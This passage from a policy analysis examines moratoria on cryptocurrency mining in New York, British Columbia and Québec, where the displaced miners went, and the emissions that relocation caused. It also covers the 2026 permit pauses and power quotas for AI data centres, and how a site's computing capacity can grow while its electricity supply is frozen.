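The industry predicted that New York's moratorium would push mining out of the state. Kristin Smith, who ran the Blockchain Association, a lobbying group, said the law threatened to send "hundreds of good paying jobs to neighboring states" (Blockworks, *New York Passes Bill Restricting Carbon-fueled Crypto Mining Operations*). She also warned in an opinion piece, *Crypto Mining Ban Will Hurt New York and Our Environment*, that the state would be turning away substantial investment. Kyle Schneps of Foundry, a mining company in Rochester, New York, that also runs a large pool, told CoinDesk (2022) that the state would become a "permanent afterthought" for the industry if the bill passed.

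Estimates of each state's share of mining cannot show whether the moratoria reduced mining or moved it. In October 2021 Foundry attributed 19.9% of its pool's hash rate to New York, according to BeInCrypto. By the end of December, Cambridge's first map of American states gave New York 9.77% of the national total (Cambridge Judge Business School's *Bitcoin mining electricity update* (2022)). New York's share appeared to halve within three months, a year before the law took effect. Most of that drop probably comes from the difference in samples, because Foundry was only one of the three pools behind Cambridge's figure.

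Foundry's sample also changed. In early 2022, Foundry had about 17% of the world's hash rate, and some big Texas miners used other pools, according to Advisor Perspectives' *America's Bitcoin Miners See Georgia as the New U.S. Hot Spot* (2022). Texas's share in Foundry's data rose from 8.43% at the end of 2021 to 28.5% in July 2023, partly because Foundry had signed up more customers there, according to CNBC's *Bitcoin miners beef up Texas operations ahead of extinction-level event*. That increase would have lowered New York's percentage even if nobody in New York had switched off a machine.

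A state's share of global mining can also fall while its own mining grows. The network's hash rate doubled during 2023, from 248 to 507 exahashes per second, according to TheEnergyMag's *Mining Map Update* (2024). A state that kept the same machines running all year would have lost about half its share.

Individual mines are better evidence. Greenidge and Digihost kept mining through the moratorium, and TeraWulf expanded quickly. TeraWulf mines at Lake Mariner, on New York's Lake Ontario shore. *Q3-2023 Report* (Harper, Mellerud and Balmy Investor, 2023) shows the company's hash rate rising from 1.4 exahashes per second in January 2023 to 5.5 in July, and attributes the growth to Lake Mariner. At 30 joules per trillion hashes, the increase needed about 120 megawatts, more than Greenidge's whole mine, although some of it was probably at TeraWulf's other site, beside a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania.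 Lake Mariner buys its power from the grid, so the law did not apply to it.

The prediction that miners would leave was therefore wrong for the mines whose fate is known. Some new investment may still have been deterred, which a list of mines would not show. Schneps said in May 2022 that uncertainty alone had already stopped companies from starting up in the state. If so, part of the law's effect came before Hochul signed it, and comparing the months before and after her signature would miss that part.

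The evidence better supports the view that New York's law restricted almost nobody, though it may have prevented a few more conversions of old power stations there. Miners had been reviving such stations. The EIA traced five small plants in New York, Pennsylvania and Montana whose combined output rose sharply from 2021, when miners moved in. Neighbouring Pennsylvania has similar plants and did not pass such a law, so it would make a good comparison, but nobody has published one.

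### What the Canadian halts kept out

The effect is easier to see in Canada, because the miners had already asked for the power. British Columbia stopped projects whose owners had requested 1,403 megawatts, and Québec withdrew about 267 megawatts that it had planned to allocate. The total, 1,670 megawatts, is about a tenth of the 16,910 megawatts that *The Unintended Carbon Consequences of Bitcoin Mining Bans* (Ibañez, Ladda and colleagues, 2024) estimates for the whole Bitcoin network. Many of the projects would never have reached construction, but even a third of that capacity would have given Canada more than 500 extra megawatts of mining.

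Canada's share of the world's hash rate fell from 6.48% in January 2022 to 2.6% in mid-2026, but the whole network grew nearly fivefold, so Canada's own hash rate probably rose from about 13 exahashes per second to 24. Newer machines use much less electricity per guess, so Canadian miners' total consumption may have changed little. One would expect this if existing mines kept their power and replaced their machines while new mines could not connect to the grid.

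The calculation combines Cambridge's 2022 figure with Luxor's 2026 figure, but the two use different methods. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *Cambridge Digital Mining Industry Report* gives another figure for Canada's share, 7.1%, from a 2024 survey of mining companies. American companies were particularly keen to take part, so the survey probably overstated the American share and understated others.

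Norway's hash rate held steady through the first half of 2026 while most other countries' fell, but the government had only proposed to halt new mines, so the figures don't yet show how a moratorium would affect mining there.

### Where the companies went

Bitfarms and Hive, two of the companies that fought Québec's freeze, were both mining abroad before the Régie eliminated the unused block in September 2023. By 2023 Bitfarms had sites in Paraguay and Argentina, where it ran older machines because power was cheaper. Hive already had operations in Iceland, Norway and Sweden.

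Companies with no stake in Québec did the same. Harper and colleagues report that Bitdeer had opened in Norway and Bit Digital in Iceland, and that Marathon, which then had the largest hash rate of any listed North American miner, was about to enter the Middle East. They attribute the trend to the search for cheap power before the 2024 halving. In the third quarter of 2023, wholesale electricity in northern Norway averaged $16 a megawatt-hour, while American industrial customers paid an average of $86, including delivery.

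Within North America, mining grew most in Texas. TheEnergyMag counted 5,420 megawatts of mining capacity in the United States and Canada at the end of 2023, run by 20 listed companies and two private ones. About half of it was in Texas. These companies' capacity there had risen by about 300 megawatts in six months, although part of the increase came from sites whose details had only just become public.

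Displaced miners have a limited choice of places to move. In August 2023 Kentucky's utility regulator rejected a power contract for a mine that would have grown to 250 megawatts, partly because it doubted the utility could expand fast enough to supply the mine. Ethiopia, which attracted miners with cheap hydropower, stopped issuing new mining permits in mid-2025.

### Other shocks to the industry

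Five other events changed where and how much people mined during these years. Each overlaps with at least one of the moratoria.

| Date | Event | Effect on mining |
|---|---|---|
| June 2021 | China orders its mines to close | The network's hash rate drops to 57 exahashes per second, then recovers to 194 by late December |
| During 2022 | The price of Bitcoin collapses while American power prices peak | Two of the largest American companies, Compute North and Core Scientific, go bankrupt |
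| September 2022 | Ethereum, the second-largest cryptocurrency, gives up proof of work | Its miners lose their income |
| April 2024 | The Bitcoin reward halves | Miners earn 3.125 new coins per block instead of 6.25 |
| 2025–2026 | Bitcoin falls by half from its October 2025 peak, and miners turn to AI | The network's hash rate falls about 12% from its December 2025 peak |

Chinese miners were still moving to North America during 2021, so New York and Canada entered 2022 after an unusual surge in mining, which distorts the starting point for comparison. Ethereum ended mining on its network when it switched to proof of stake, two months before New York's law, and its electricity demand is now 0.005% of Bitcoin's. The hash rate maps don't show this change because they track only Bitcoin.

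The 2022 slump is the biggest obstacle to measuring the moratoria's effect. Manitoba, New York, British Columbia and Québec all stopped new mines between November 2022 and January 2023, when mining was barely profitable. In November and December, a machine needing 30 joules per trillion guesses earned about 8.6 cents per kilowatt-hour, while the average American industrial customer paid 8.5 cents for electricity. Few people would have been building new mines then, even without a moratorium. By the end of September 2023 the coin price had recovered by 63%, so a simple comparison with the low point would make the moratoria appear to have encouraged mining.

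Philpot also attributes the 2026 decline to economics. Canada and the United States each lost about 8% of their hash rate between March and June, though most US states had no limits on mining. In both countries, owners switched off unprofitable machines and converted sites to AI work. Ethan Vera, Luxor's chief operating officer, calls this a structural shift in which miners are "being revalued as energy and AI infrastructure". Luxor sells services to miners, but its account is consistent with what happened to Greenidge and Bitfarms.

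A severe enough policy can show up in these estimates. Kazakhstan rationed miners' electricity and introduced a tax that raised the cost of power for miners on the grid to at least 5.5 US cents a kilowatt-hour. Its miners told the government in 2023 that the country's share of world mining had fallen from 14% to 4%. They were lobbying against the tax, but their 14% figure is close to Cambridge's. New York's law affected far less mining, so its effect could easily be too small to distinguish from errors in the maps.

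### What China's ban reveals about relocation

George, Han and Salvo (2026) used difference-in-differences to study China's ban. They compared changes in provinces that had hosted mines with changes elsewhere over the same period. This removes the influence of anything that affected all the provinces equally, such as a national economic slowdown.

George and colleagues found that China's mining ban lowered the country's total electricity use by 0.59%, or roughly 50 million megawatt-hours a year. China then exported more mining machines to established mining areas in the United States, where electricity use rose. Much of the extra power came from fossil fuels, especially old coal plants. This relocation reduced the ban's global effect by a third.

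That leaves two-thirds of the effect intact, yet the network's hash rate more than tripled in the six months after its low point in June 2021. Both findings can be true, because miners can restore the number of guesses with newer machines that use less electricity per guess, and the network might have been larger still without the ban. The offset would be larger than a third if the estimate leaves out machines that went to Kazakhstan and other countries.

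The result does not apply directly to a moratorium. China closed working mines, whose owners had machines to sell or ship, whereas British Columbia refused prospective miners, who might not have bought any. In the longer run, economic theory predicts more replacement than George and colleagues measured. Ibañez and colleagues expect the hash rate to return to its old level unless the coin's price changes, because miners elsewhere share the same fixed reward and earn more, which attracts new machines.

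Electricity use would still fall if the replacement mines paid more for power. But Québec now charges large mines about 4.8 US cents a kilowatt-hour, close to the median of 4.5 cents in the Cambridge survey. A miner turned away from Québec could probably find power at a similar price elsewhere, so the theory predicts only a small drop in electricity use.

Ibañez and colleagues used this reasoning to simulate bans in many countries and American states. They assumed that a ban closes every mine and that the hash rate moves to all other places in proportion to their existing shares. Under these assumptions, a ban in Canada would add 2.5 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year to global emissions, a ban in New York would add 1.5 million and a ban in Norway would add 0.58 million. A ban in Kazakhstan, where coal dominates, could cut them by 3.4 million tonnes. If a ban closes only half the mines,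 each effect is about half as large. They recommend that places with clean electricity attract miners, for example through tax breaks.

The simulation assumes that mines relocate, so it is not evidence that they do. It also models the closure of all mines, which none of the moratoria attempted. The result for New York is fragile, because a ban raises emissions in the model only if the state's mines emit less than the network average of about 300 grams of carbon dioxide per kilowatt-hour. The figures attributed to DEC's draft study work out at about 390 grams for the state's 11 known mines, in which case moving them would lower emissions. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because DEC may have counted emissions that the model leaves out, such as methane that leaks before the gas reaches the plant.

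### Moving 100 megawatts from Québec to a gas-fired grid

Suppose a 100-megawatt mine cannot get power in Québec and opens on a grid where gas plants meet any extra demand. Running all year, it would use 876,000 megawatt-hours. Ibañez and colleagues use an emission factor of 490 grams per kilowatt-hour for gas. For hydropower, they use zero for direct emissions, or 24 grams over the dam's whole life, including construction.

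- In Québec, the mine causes no emissions at the dam, or about 21,000 tonnes a year over the dam's life cycle.
- On the gas-fired grid, it causes about 429,000 tonnes a year.
- If old coal plants supply it instead, at 820 grams, the figure is about 718,000 tonnes.

A mine in Texas might emit less than the second figure because it would switch off when power was expensive. Harper and colleagues calculate that a West Texas miner with typical machines would have run for about 80% of the hours in the summer quarter of 2023. If the mine ran at that rate all year, the gas figure would fall to 343,000 tonnes.

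The comparison must also account for what else Québec can do with the electricity. If it has a surplus and no other buyer, the water stays in the reservoir or spills past the turbines. If it exports the power, a gas plant in a neighbouring state can run less. The next table shows the net change in emissions for each case, first if mining elsewhere fully replaces the mine, then if it replaces only a third, similar to the offset George and colleagues found for China.

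| What happens to Québec's hydropower | Mine fully replaced on gas power | One-third replaced |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody uses it | +429,000 tonnes | +143,000 tonnes |
| Québec exports it and displaces gas power | 0 | −286,000 tonnes |

The first row is closer to Québec's position in 2018, when Hydro-Québec had surplus power, and the second is closer to its position in 2023, when the surplus had almost gone. By then, refusing a mine also freed power for Québec's own factories, heating and vehicles, and the saving depended on what fuel that power replaced.

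The effect of moving a mine on emissions depends as much on where it goes as on where it started. Bitfarms has machines in Paraguay, which gets nearly all its electricity from dams, so a mine that moved there from Québec would add almost no emissions at the power station. New York's law, by contrast, targeted mines that burned fuel on site. If the state refused a 100-megawatt gas-fired mine, the mine would emit 429,000 tonnes a year less by opening on spare hydropower in Paraguay than it would have in New York, but 289,000 tonnes more by opening on coal power in Kentucky.

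## What happened when the same tools were turned on AI data centres?

In 2026 New York paused state environmental permits for large data centres of every kind, treating Bitcoin mines and AI data centres much alike. It did so through the same agency that had withheld air permits from gas-fired mines. British Columbia and Québec instead rationed electricity to AI companies while refusing it to new miners or pricing them out. British Columbia announced its offer to AI companies together with its permanent ban on new mines.

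### The legislature's one-year pause

In 2022, six large projects with a combined demand of about 1,045 megawatts were waiting to connect to New York's grid. By the end of 2025 there were 48, with a combined demand of about 12,000 megawatts, according to Best Law Firms' *New York State Legislature Passes First-in-the-Nation Data Center Moratorium* (2026). The 2025 total is more than a hundred times the capacity of the Greenidge mine.

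Senator Kristen Gonzalez introduced a bill for a one-year ban on new data centres on 1 June 2026. Both houses passed it three days later, by 44 votes to 16 in the Senate and 102 to 39 in the Assembly, much wider margins than those for the 2022 mining law. Bloomberg Government's *New York Lawmakers Send Hochul One-Year Ban on New Data Centers* (2026) reports that lawmakers cited voters' fears about electricity bills, with elections due in November.

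The New York State Senate bill *Responsible Data Center Development Act* (2026) would stop DEC from issuing any "permit, certificate, registration, license, or other form of approval" to a data centre with a peak demand of 20 megawatts or more. The halt would last one year from the day the act took effect. It would not apply to sites already under construction by then, or to renewals or modifications of existing DEC approvals.

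The act never mentions AI. It defines a data centre by its "computing infrastructure" and its connection to a public utility, so it would probably cover large proof-of-work mines on grid power, which the 2022 law left out. The new act is looser on expansion, because an existing site could grow by modifying its permit, whereas the 2022 law barred renewals that let a mine use more power.

Most of the act would outlast the pause, and its permanent duties depend on a site's size:

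| Peak demand | Main permanent duties |
|---|---|
| 1 megawatt or more | Meet energy-efficiency goals that a state agency will set |
| 5 megawatts or more | Buy a third of its electricity from renewable sources by 2030, two-thirds by 2035 and 90% by 2040; pay builders the public-works wage |
| 20 megawatts or more | Hold a public hearing at least three months before DEC issues any approval; pay separate electricity and water rates; fund a programme for the host community |

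The separate electricity rate goes further than Plattsburgh's Rider A, which makes miners pay for the extra power bought because of them. The act would also charge large data centres for any rise in wholesale prices that they cause across the state, the effect that Benetton and colleagues tried to measure for mining. The Public Service Commission would have to separate that effect every year from the effects of cold weather and gas prices.

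The Business Council of New York State, which lobbies for employers, opposed the bill. In its memo, *S.10642 (Gonzalez)/A .11560 (Rules/Barrett)*, the council points out that the act's environmental report is due 18 months after the act becomes law, six months after the pause ends, and calls this "delay for the sake of delay". This is a good objection, since the 2022 law at least required its study to be finished before the pause ended, though DEC missed the deadline. According to Best Law Firms, the Commission has until 2030 to write the new rates, which weakens the possible defence that the year would give it time to do so.

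The Council also complains that the report would count the public money data centres receive but not what they contribute to the economy. It objects that the renewable-energy rule excludes nuclear power, although the state's target for 2040 is zero emissions, not exclusively renewable energy. Its claim that a 20-megawatt site could need more than 500 acres of solar panels is weaker, because the act requires on-site generation only as far as is practical and the owner could buy the rest.

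### How Executive Order 62 works

In May, Governor Hochul said that a full moratorium was not under discussion (Willard, 2026, *WNYC's Jon Campbell discusses how Gov. Hochul has positioned herself*). On 14 July, with the bill passed but unsigned, she imposed a moratorium through Executive Order 62. Her staff told reporters that an order was the fastest way to act while she negotiated with the legislature (Axios, 2026, *New York offers Democrats a roadmap for data center fight*).

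The order tells DEC to hold certain applications in abeyance, which means setting them aside without approving or refusing them. An application goes on hold if it meets all of these conditions:

1. The data centre uses, or could use, 50 megawatts or more. Buildings on adjoining sites count as one.
2. Its main purpose is not manufacturing, research, education or medical care.
3. The developer needs a discretionary approval from DEC to build or expand.
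4. DEC had not declared the application complete by 14 July 2026.

The words "could use" matter because a site can grow under an unchanged permit, as Greenidge did when it started mining. The rule about adjoining sites addresses a concern Hydro-Québec had that miners might split one large project into several small ones. A company could still build two 49-megawatt data centres a few miles apart.

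An approval is discretionary if officials must use judgement in granting it, such as a permit to fill a wetland, and non-discretionary if anyone who meets fixed conditions is entitled to it. The legislature's act would withhold both kinds, including simple registrations. Under the order, a developer who needs only non-discretionary approvals, or nothing from DEC, can go ahead. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Key Takeaways from New York Data Center Permitting Pause* (2026) expects this to become one of the main issues for developers, since the order also does not affect local zoning and building permits. A large data centre that buys its power from the grid and sits on dry land with town water may need little from the state.

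The pause ends when the Department of Public Service, the Public Service Commission's staff agency, submits a final generic environmental impact statement on data centres and its findings. Hochul described a pause of up to one year in her press release, but the order has no deadline, as Phillips Lytle's *New York State Issues Data Center Moratorium* (2026) noted on the day she signed it.

| | 2022 mining law | 2026 act, if signed | Executive Order 62 |
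|---|---|---|---|
| Sites covered | Mines supplied behind the meter by fossil-fuel plants, of any size | Data centres of 20 MW or more | Data centres of 50 MW or more |
| What DEC withholds | Air permits | Every kind of approval | Discretionary approvals |
| Applications already under way | Exempt if filed before the law took effect | Caught, unless construction has started | Caught, unless DEC had declared them complete |
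| Main exemption by use | None, since it covered only mining | Sites that a public research institution controls | Manufacturing, research, education and medical care |
| End of the pause | After two years | After one year | When the study is final |
| Deadline for the study | One year | 18 months | None |

As written, the act has narrower exemptions than the executive order, although DLA Piper's *Executive Order pauses DEC permits for data centers in New York* (2026) says both 2026 measures carry the order's wider ones. For example, the order would exempt a private hospital group's own 25-megawatt data centre on two separate grounds, size and purpose, but the act would stop it.

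The third row shows the biggest change from 2022. Greenidge escaped the mining law by filing early, but under the order DEC must also have accepted the application as complete. A company that filed a year before the order but still owed DEC one report is on hold, while a rival whose application DEC accepted on 13 July is not.

The order also directed the state's development agency to advise towns on bargaining with developers, and in September the agency suggested that they ask for at least $1 million per megawatt. Its president, Hope Knight, explained that data centres "are not major local job generators", according to a Reuters report carried by CNA, *New York proposes $1 million per megawatt community investment for data centers*. Plattsburgh's residents had said the same about mines. The order also asked the Department of Public Service to consider a developer-financed fund to pay for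 grid improvements and insure other customers against the cost of lines built for data centres that never open.

### Could a governor do this alone?

Davis Wright Tremaine lists four open legal questions: whether a governor may suspend permit processing, whether the order amounts to a new regulation made without the required procedure, whether developers who have already spent heavily have rights that the state must respect, and whether similar projects may be treated differently because of differences in their paperwork.

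The first looks the most serious. New York's Environmental Conservation Law sets deadlines for DEC to decide an application once it is complete, and outside a declared disaster a governor has no general power to suspend a statute. The order avoids open conflict with the law by holding only incomplete applications, for which the decision deadline has not started to run. But under the state's review rules, an application stays incomplete until an agency has accepted a draft impact statement for that project or decided that it needs none. National Law Review's *New York Enacts First Statewide Moratorium on Data Centers* (2026) interprets the order as barring these project-by-project reviews for now. If that is right, a developer could send DEC everything it asked for and the deadline would still not start to run. A court might treat this as an agency deciding the order of its own work, or as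 an indirect suspension of the statute.

The claim about existing rights is probably weaker for most developers. In New York a landowner usually gains a protected right to build by doing substantial work under a valid permit, which a company with an incomplete application does not have. The order is also safer under the distinction Elkin drew for mining, because it withholds DEC's approvals without changing utilities' duty to connect customers.

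Thompson Hine's *New York Hits Pause on Hyperscale Data Centers* described legal challenges as likely, though nobody had filed one when the firm wrote it. Developers have had some success against local governments. In Hill County, Texas, a developer sued over a one-year ban, arguing that the county had no authority to pass it. The county rescinded the ban a week later, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI data center developers begin suing local jurisdictions behind bans and moratoriums*. In Tennessee, a cryptocurrency miner has sued Hawkins County over a data centre ban written for AI.

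### The study that decides how long the pause lasts

DEC's slowness used up the mining pause, but under the order a slow study lengthens the pause. That removes one weakness of the mining law and creates another, because the length of the halt now depends on officials who answer to the governor. Bommarito advised local governments to set a fixed period with an automatic expiry, and the order has neither.

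The Commission issued a draft scope, the list of what the study will examine, on 17 September 2026. DEC's mining study took 16 months to get from a draft scope to a draft statement. At that pace, the new study's draft would appear in January 2028 and the final version later. To finish by July 2027, as Hochul's press release implies, the state would have to get from draft scope to final statement in ten months.

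The Commission allowed 30 days for comments and planned no hearings at that stage. Anna Kelles, who wrote the 2022 mining law, and Senator Liz Krueger led 56 legislators in asking for 120 days and five hearings, according to the New York State Senate's *Legislators Urge PSC To Allow More Time For Public Comment* (2026). Kelles argued that questions left out of the scope "may never receive the scrutiny they deserve". The deadline was extended by about two weeks, to 4 November.

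On that day 24 groups, including Earthjustice, told the Commission that the scope was too narrow. *New York data center review will examine utility costs* (2026) reports that the draft does cover water, farmland, noise, odour, public health and effects on disadvantaged communities. The groups' stronger point is about what the study would compare. The Commission placed the study inside an existing proceeding on how large customers connect to the grid, so the "action" under review is largely a change in connection rules. The draft's "no action" case assumes that data centres keep growing without any new safeguards, according to readMedia's *Protect New Yorkers From AI Data Centers!* (2026), which carries Earthjustice's statement.

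If 8,000 megawatts of data centres would be built under today's rules and 7,000 under the new ones (figures invented for illustration), a study comparing those two cases would measure the effect of building 1,000 megawatts fewer. It could leave out how 7,000 megawatts would affect the state's water or emissions compared with building none, which is what the pause was supposed to find out. The groups asked for a third case with no new data centres. They also asked the Commission to study a compulsory state permit for every new data centre, because even the largest can sometimes avoid state permitting, and to spell out a role for DEC and the health department. New York City raised some of the same concerns in its comments.

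The Commission had held one technical conference, on 28 October. On 16 November, Earthjustice also objected that the presenters there had assumed fossil fuels would supply new data centres until somewhere between 2035 and 2040 (readMedia, *Experts and Advocates Tell Hochul*, 2026). It asked for a second conference, on renewable power, but there is little time for one because the Commission's staff must publish a full proposal on large connections by 12 February 2027.

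### The bill in December 2026

By early December Hochul had neither signed nor vetoed the legislature's bill, and she had until the end of the year to decide. Jon Campbell, who covers Albany for the New York radio station WNYC, told Willard that technology companies could live with her order but "really, really hate" the bill. Gonzalez spoke at a rally for the bill on 2 December. Dalban (2026), in *New York Lawmakers Say the State's Data Center Moratorium Doesn't Go Far*, described the bill as still making its way to the governor's desk.

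Bill Conrad, an Assembly member who voted for the bill, expected Hochul to seek amendments and said in Buffalo Toronto Public Media's *Push still on for more extensive data center legislation* (2026) that such talks often last until December. While Hochul delayed signing the 2022 mining law, applicants could still file under the old rules. This time her order already covers the largest projects, so delay mainly benefits those between 20 and 50 megawatts. A 45-megawatt data centre running all year would use about 394,000 megawatt-hours, enough for well over 30,000 homes at British Columbia's average household use.

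If she signed the act on December 31, its pause would run to the end of 2027, and the environmental report would be due six months after that. The AI facility planned at the old Greenidge site would fall below the thresholds in both the act and the order.

### British Columbia and Québec make room for AI

When British Columbia made its mining ban permanent in October 2025, it also announced that data centres would compete for power. B.C. Hydro opened the first round in January 2026, offering 400 megawatts, with 300 for AI and 100 for other data centres. Applicants compete partly on price and partly on what they promise the province, including jobs, First Nations participation, and the storage of Canadian data in Canada. The competition replaces the first-come, first-served queue, which the government had complained about.

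At full power all year, 400 megawatts would use 3.5 million megawatt-hours, about two-thirds of the expected output of the Site C dam and less than a third of what the 21 halted mining projects would have used. The province has therefore both favoured and limited AI. An AI company that loses the competition is for now in much the same position as a miner, except that it can bid again and miners cannot bid at all.

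Québec has no such quota. The government still allocates power to large data centres one project at a time, with the minister's authorisation. The size at which a project needs permission is 100 times as large for a data centre as for a mine.

At Hydro-Québec's proposed rate of 13 Canadian cents per kilowatt-hour, a 100-megawatt data centre would pay about C$57 million more a year than it does now. AI companies can afford this far more easily than miners can. If an AI chip rents for C$3 an hour and draws 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of cooling and networking, it earns more than C$2 per kilowatt-hour, and electricity at 13 cents takes about 6% of that. The Bitcoin machines in the earlier Québec example earned between 6 and 13 cents per kilowatt-hour.

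A single price of 13 cents for both industries would therefore have driven out most miners without singling them out, provided the coin price stayed near the level in that example. The extra 6.5 cents that Hydro-Québec wants from miners is hard to explain as cost recovery, because a mine that must switch off at the winter peak should cost no more to supply than a data centre that runs through it. The government's own reason was that it thinks mining brings few benefits. Justice Oral found nothing improper in that judgement, though she annulled the cabinet's orders on both rates.

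### Is it consistent to refuse miners and welcome AI?

Governments' arguments against cryptocurrency mines largely apply to AI data centres too. Both run almost constantly, use enormous amounts of power and employ few people once construction ends. Clyde Vanel in New York and the governing parties in Norway made much the same point in 2022 when they objected to singling out mining.

When Conifex switched its plans for two sites in British Columbia from mining to AI, it wanted the same amount of power. The power lines, the dams and the load on the coldest evening of the year would have been almost identical. Justice Riley's first reason for upholding the pause, that mining's electricity demand was unusual enough to justify different treatment, would have applied to the AI plans too. Only his second reason, that the cabinet may choose among industries for the sake of wider energy policy, supports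 treating the two differently.

For managing the winter peak alone, miners are better customers than AI data centres because they can switch off. An AI company can move some work to other hours, but it cannot shut down for an evening if it is answering users' requests, and its chips cost so much that leaving them idle is expensive.

A better argument for the distinction is that turning away a mine leaves Bitcoin's users no worse off, whereas refusing a data centre means that somebody does without computing, pays more for it or buys it from abroad. Buying from abroad matters to a government that wants hospitals or public agencies to keep their data at home, and British Columbia's preference for domestic data storage rests on this argument. The argument is sound for computing that the province's own residents and institutions use, but much weaker for a data centre that trains models for a foreign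 company's worldwide customers. A quota for "AI" in general admits both kinds of data centre.

The rate gives Québec another reason, because a customer paying 13 cents for power that would otherwise sell for less helps to hold down everybody else's bill. By that reasoning, though, Québec should also accept a miner who offered the same price. British Columbia could have let miners enter its competition and lose. Excluding them meant it didn't have to judge their bids, and removed the risk that one might win on price when Bitcoin was high.

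### Other pauses on data centres

Maine nearly acted before New York. In April 2026 its legislature passed a moratorium on data centres of 20 megawatts or more that would have run until November 2027, but Governor Janet Mills vetoed it. She objected that it made no exception for a project at a closed paper mill in the town of Jay. Officials in Massena had similarly welcomed Coinmint to a disused smelter.

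Texas, where mining had grown most, announced its own moratorium on 3 August pending a state audit. Mondaq's *Using Temporary Pauses To Develop Permanent Regulation* counts ten similar bills in six states and a moratorium by the city of Seattle. It also describes a federal bill from Senator Bernie Sanders that would halt construction nationwide until Congress passes safeguards against the dangers of AI. Most state and local pauses concern water, noise and utility bills, so a data centre that solved those problems could in principle open, but under Sanders's bill it would still have to wait for Congress. Plattsburgh's proposed law of 2026 would put mines and AI data centres under the same 12-month halt, eight years after the city's first moratorium.

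European authorities had used these tools on data centres earlier. In 2019 Amsterdam and neighbouring Haarlemmermeer stopped approving new data centres for a year, saying they took up scarce land and grid capacity. Amsterdam replaced the pause in 2020 with designated zones, efficiency standards and a cap on growth. The Dutch government followed in 2022 with a nine-month national halt on the largest sites while it wrote permanent rules. Unlike New York's mining moratorium, both pauses ended with the restrictions they were meant to allow time to prepare.

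Ireland's grid operator, EirGrid, in effect stopped connecting new data centres around Dublin from about 2022, and expected the freeze to last until 2028. Data centres used about 22% of the country's metered electricity in 2024, up from 5% in 2015. In December 2025 the energy regulator ended the freeze early and set conditions instead. A large new data centre must have generators or batteries, on site or nearby, that can match its demand. After a transition of about six years, it must also cover 80% of its yearly use with new Irish renewable power. For a 100-megawatt site running all year, that is about 700,000 megawatt-hours, or the output of roughly 270 megawatts of new wind turbines if they produce 30% of their maximum on average.

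## Does freezing permits and power freeze computing?

A freeze on permits or electricity slows the growth of computing but does not stop it. Owners of existing sites can replace their machines and do more computing with the same power, and some companies have opened new sites despite a freeze. AI companies will pay far more than miners to get around a freeze, because they earn nearly thirty times as much from each megawatt-hour.

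### More computing from the same megawatts

A site's computing capacity is its power multiplied by the computation its machines do per unit of energy. If the power is fixed, capacity can still grow in a year by

$$\frac{\Delta C}{C} = r \times g$$

Here C is the capacity, r is the share of machines (by power draw) that the owner replaces, and g is how much more computation the new machines do per unit of energy than the old ones.

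Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) estimates the rate of improvement for the best AI chips. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance estimated that mining machines became 24% more energy-efficient over the year to June 2024. Replacement rates vary, but if owners replaced a quarter of their machines each year, a mine's computing power would grow by 6% in the first year (0.25 × 24%) with the same power supply, and an AI data centre's by 10%.

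Growth speeds up after that because the owner replaces machines that are further behind the newest. They are one year behind in the first year, and the remaining originals are four years behind by the fourth. The table shows a site that starts with all new machines and never gets more power.

| Years into the freeze | Computing at a mine | Computing at an AI data centre |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 |
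| 1 | 106 | 110 |
| 2 | 119 | 134 |
| 3 | 142 | 178 |
| 4 | 176 | 249 |

From then on the site's computing capacity grows by the full 24% or 40% a year. A site whose machines were already evenly mixed in age when the freeze began would grow at that pace from the start. Epoch AI's figure is for the chips' rated output, so a real data centre may gain less.

The Bitcoin network's efficiency has improved at about the rate in the table. According to preliminary Cambridge estimates in TheEnergyMag's *Bitcoin Power Use Jumps 38% with Greener Energy Mix*, the network's electricity use rose from 138 to about 190 million megawatt-hours a year between June 2024 and December 2025. TheEnergyMag's *Bitcoin Hashprice Falls to Record Low* (2025) puts the hash rate at about 1,060 exahashes per second in late November 2025. These figures imply that the average machine needed about 20 joules for a trillion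 guesses, down from 28.2 in June 2024. That is 38% more guesses per joule in 18 months, or 24% a year. Better machines therefore contributed about as much to the network's growth as extra electricity did, though some of those machines went into new sites that a freeze would have prevented.

A single company can do this faster. In November 2024 Hut 8, which had mines in Texas, Alberta and New York, ordered $100 million of new machines to re-equip 111 megawatts of its capacity. TheEnergyMag's *Hut 8 Buys 6.7 EH/s of S21+ Bitcoin Miners for Fleet Upgrade* (2024) reported that the company expected its hash rate to rise from 5.6 to 9.3 exahashes per second and the energy for a trillion guesses to fall from 31.7 joules to 19.9. Multiplying the two gives a power draw of about 178 megawatts before the upgrade and 185 after, so the company expected 66% more guesses for 4% more power. Hut 8 (2025)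 reported that it had reached 9.3 exahashes per second at 20.1 joules per trillion guesses by the end of March 2025.

One of the company's sites is a 50-megawatt mine at Niagara Falls, New York. The state's 2022 law would not have prevented an upgrade like this even at a gas-fired mine, because it restricted a mine's electricity use but not its number of guesses. Québec's dedicated block was also a limit in megawatts.

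### Projects already approved, and the three towers in Amsterdam

Most halts spare projects that already have approval, and the largest data centres take years to build. According to Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times*, Crusoe planned to reach 1.2 gigawatts at Abilene, Texas, two years after construction began, while Meta's Hyperion site, at more than 1.5 gigawatts, would take four or five years. A one-year freeze on new permits could therefore end before it changed how much capacity opened. Brookings' *Data center moratoriums are not a substitute for oversight* (2026) also expects American moratoria not to slow projects already under way.

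The nine-month Dutch halt of 2022 left out most of the disputed projects. According to DutchNews.nl's *Dutch call a halt to new massive data centres* (2022), it did not cover the very large data centre Facebook planned at Zeewolde and exempted two other areas where Google and Microsoft wanted to build.

In Amsterdam, the British developer Pure DC is building three 85-metre data centre towers in the western port area, with Microsoft as the only tenant. W.Media's *Microsoft’s upcoming data center in Amsterdam raises power and land use concerns* puts their demand at 26 megawatts each, 78 in total. That is as much as Haarlem's households use, according to Techzine's *Microsoft leases new hyperscale data center in Amsterdam*. National rules confine hyperscale data centres, the largest kind, to two parts of the country. Reuters reports that the city has also barred new data centres and expansions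 from April 2025 until at least 2030.

The province of North Holland approved the project's three towers one by one, each under its own permit. DutchNews.nl's *Massive Amsterdam Microsoft data centre gets green light* (2026) reports that when provincial councillors objected, the province answered that "these three separate data centres" did not meet the legal criteria for a hyperscale. DutchNews.nl says the project could go ahead under both bans because the developer had announced it in 2016, before either ban. The split may have been unnecessary, so the case does not show whether splitting alone would get a new project approved. Meanwhile, a shortage of grid capacity in Amsterdam threatens plans for 30,000 homes and 50 schools.

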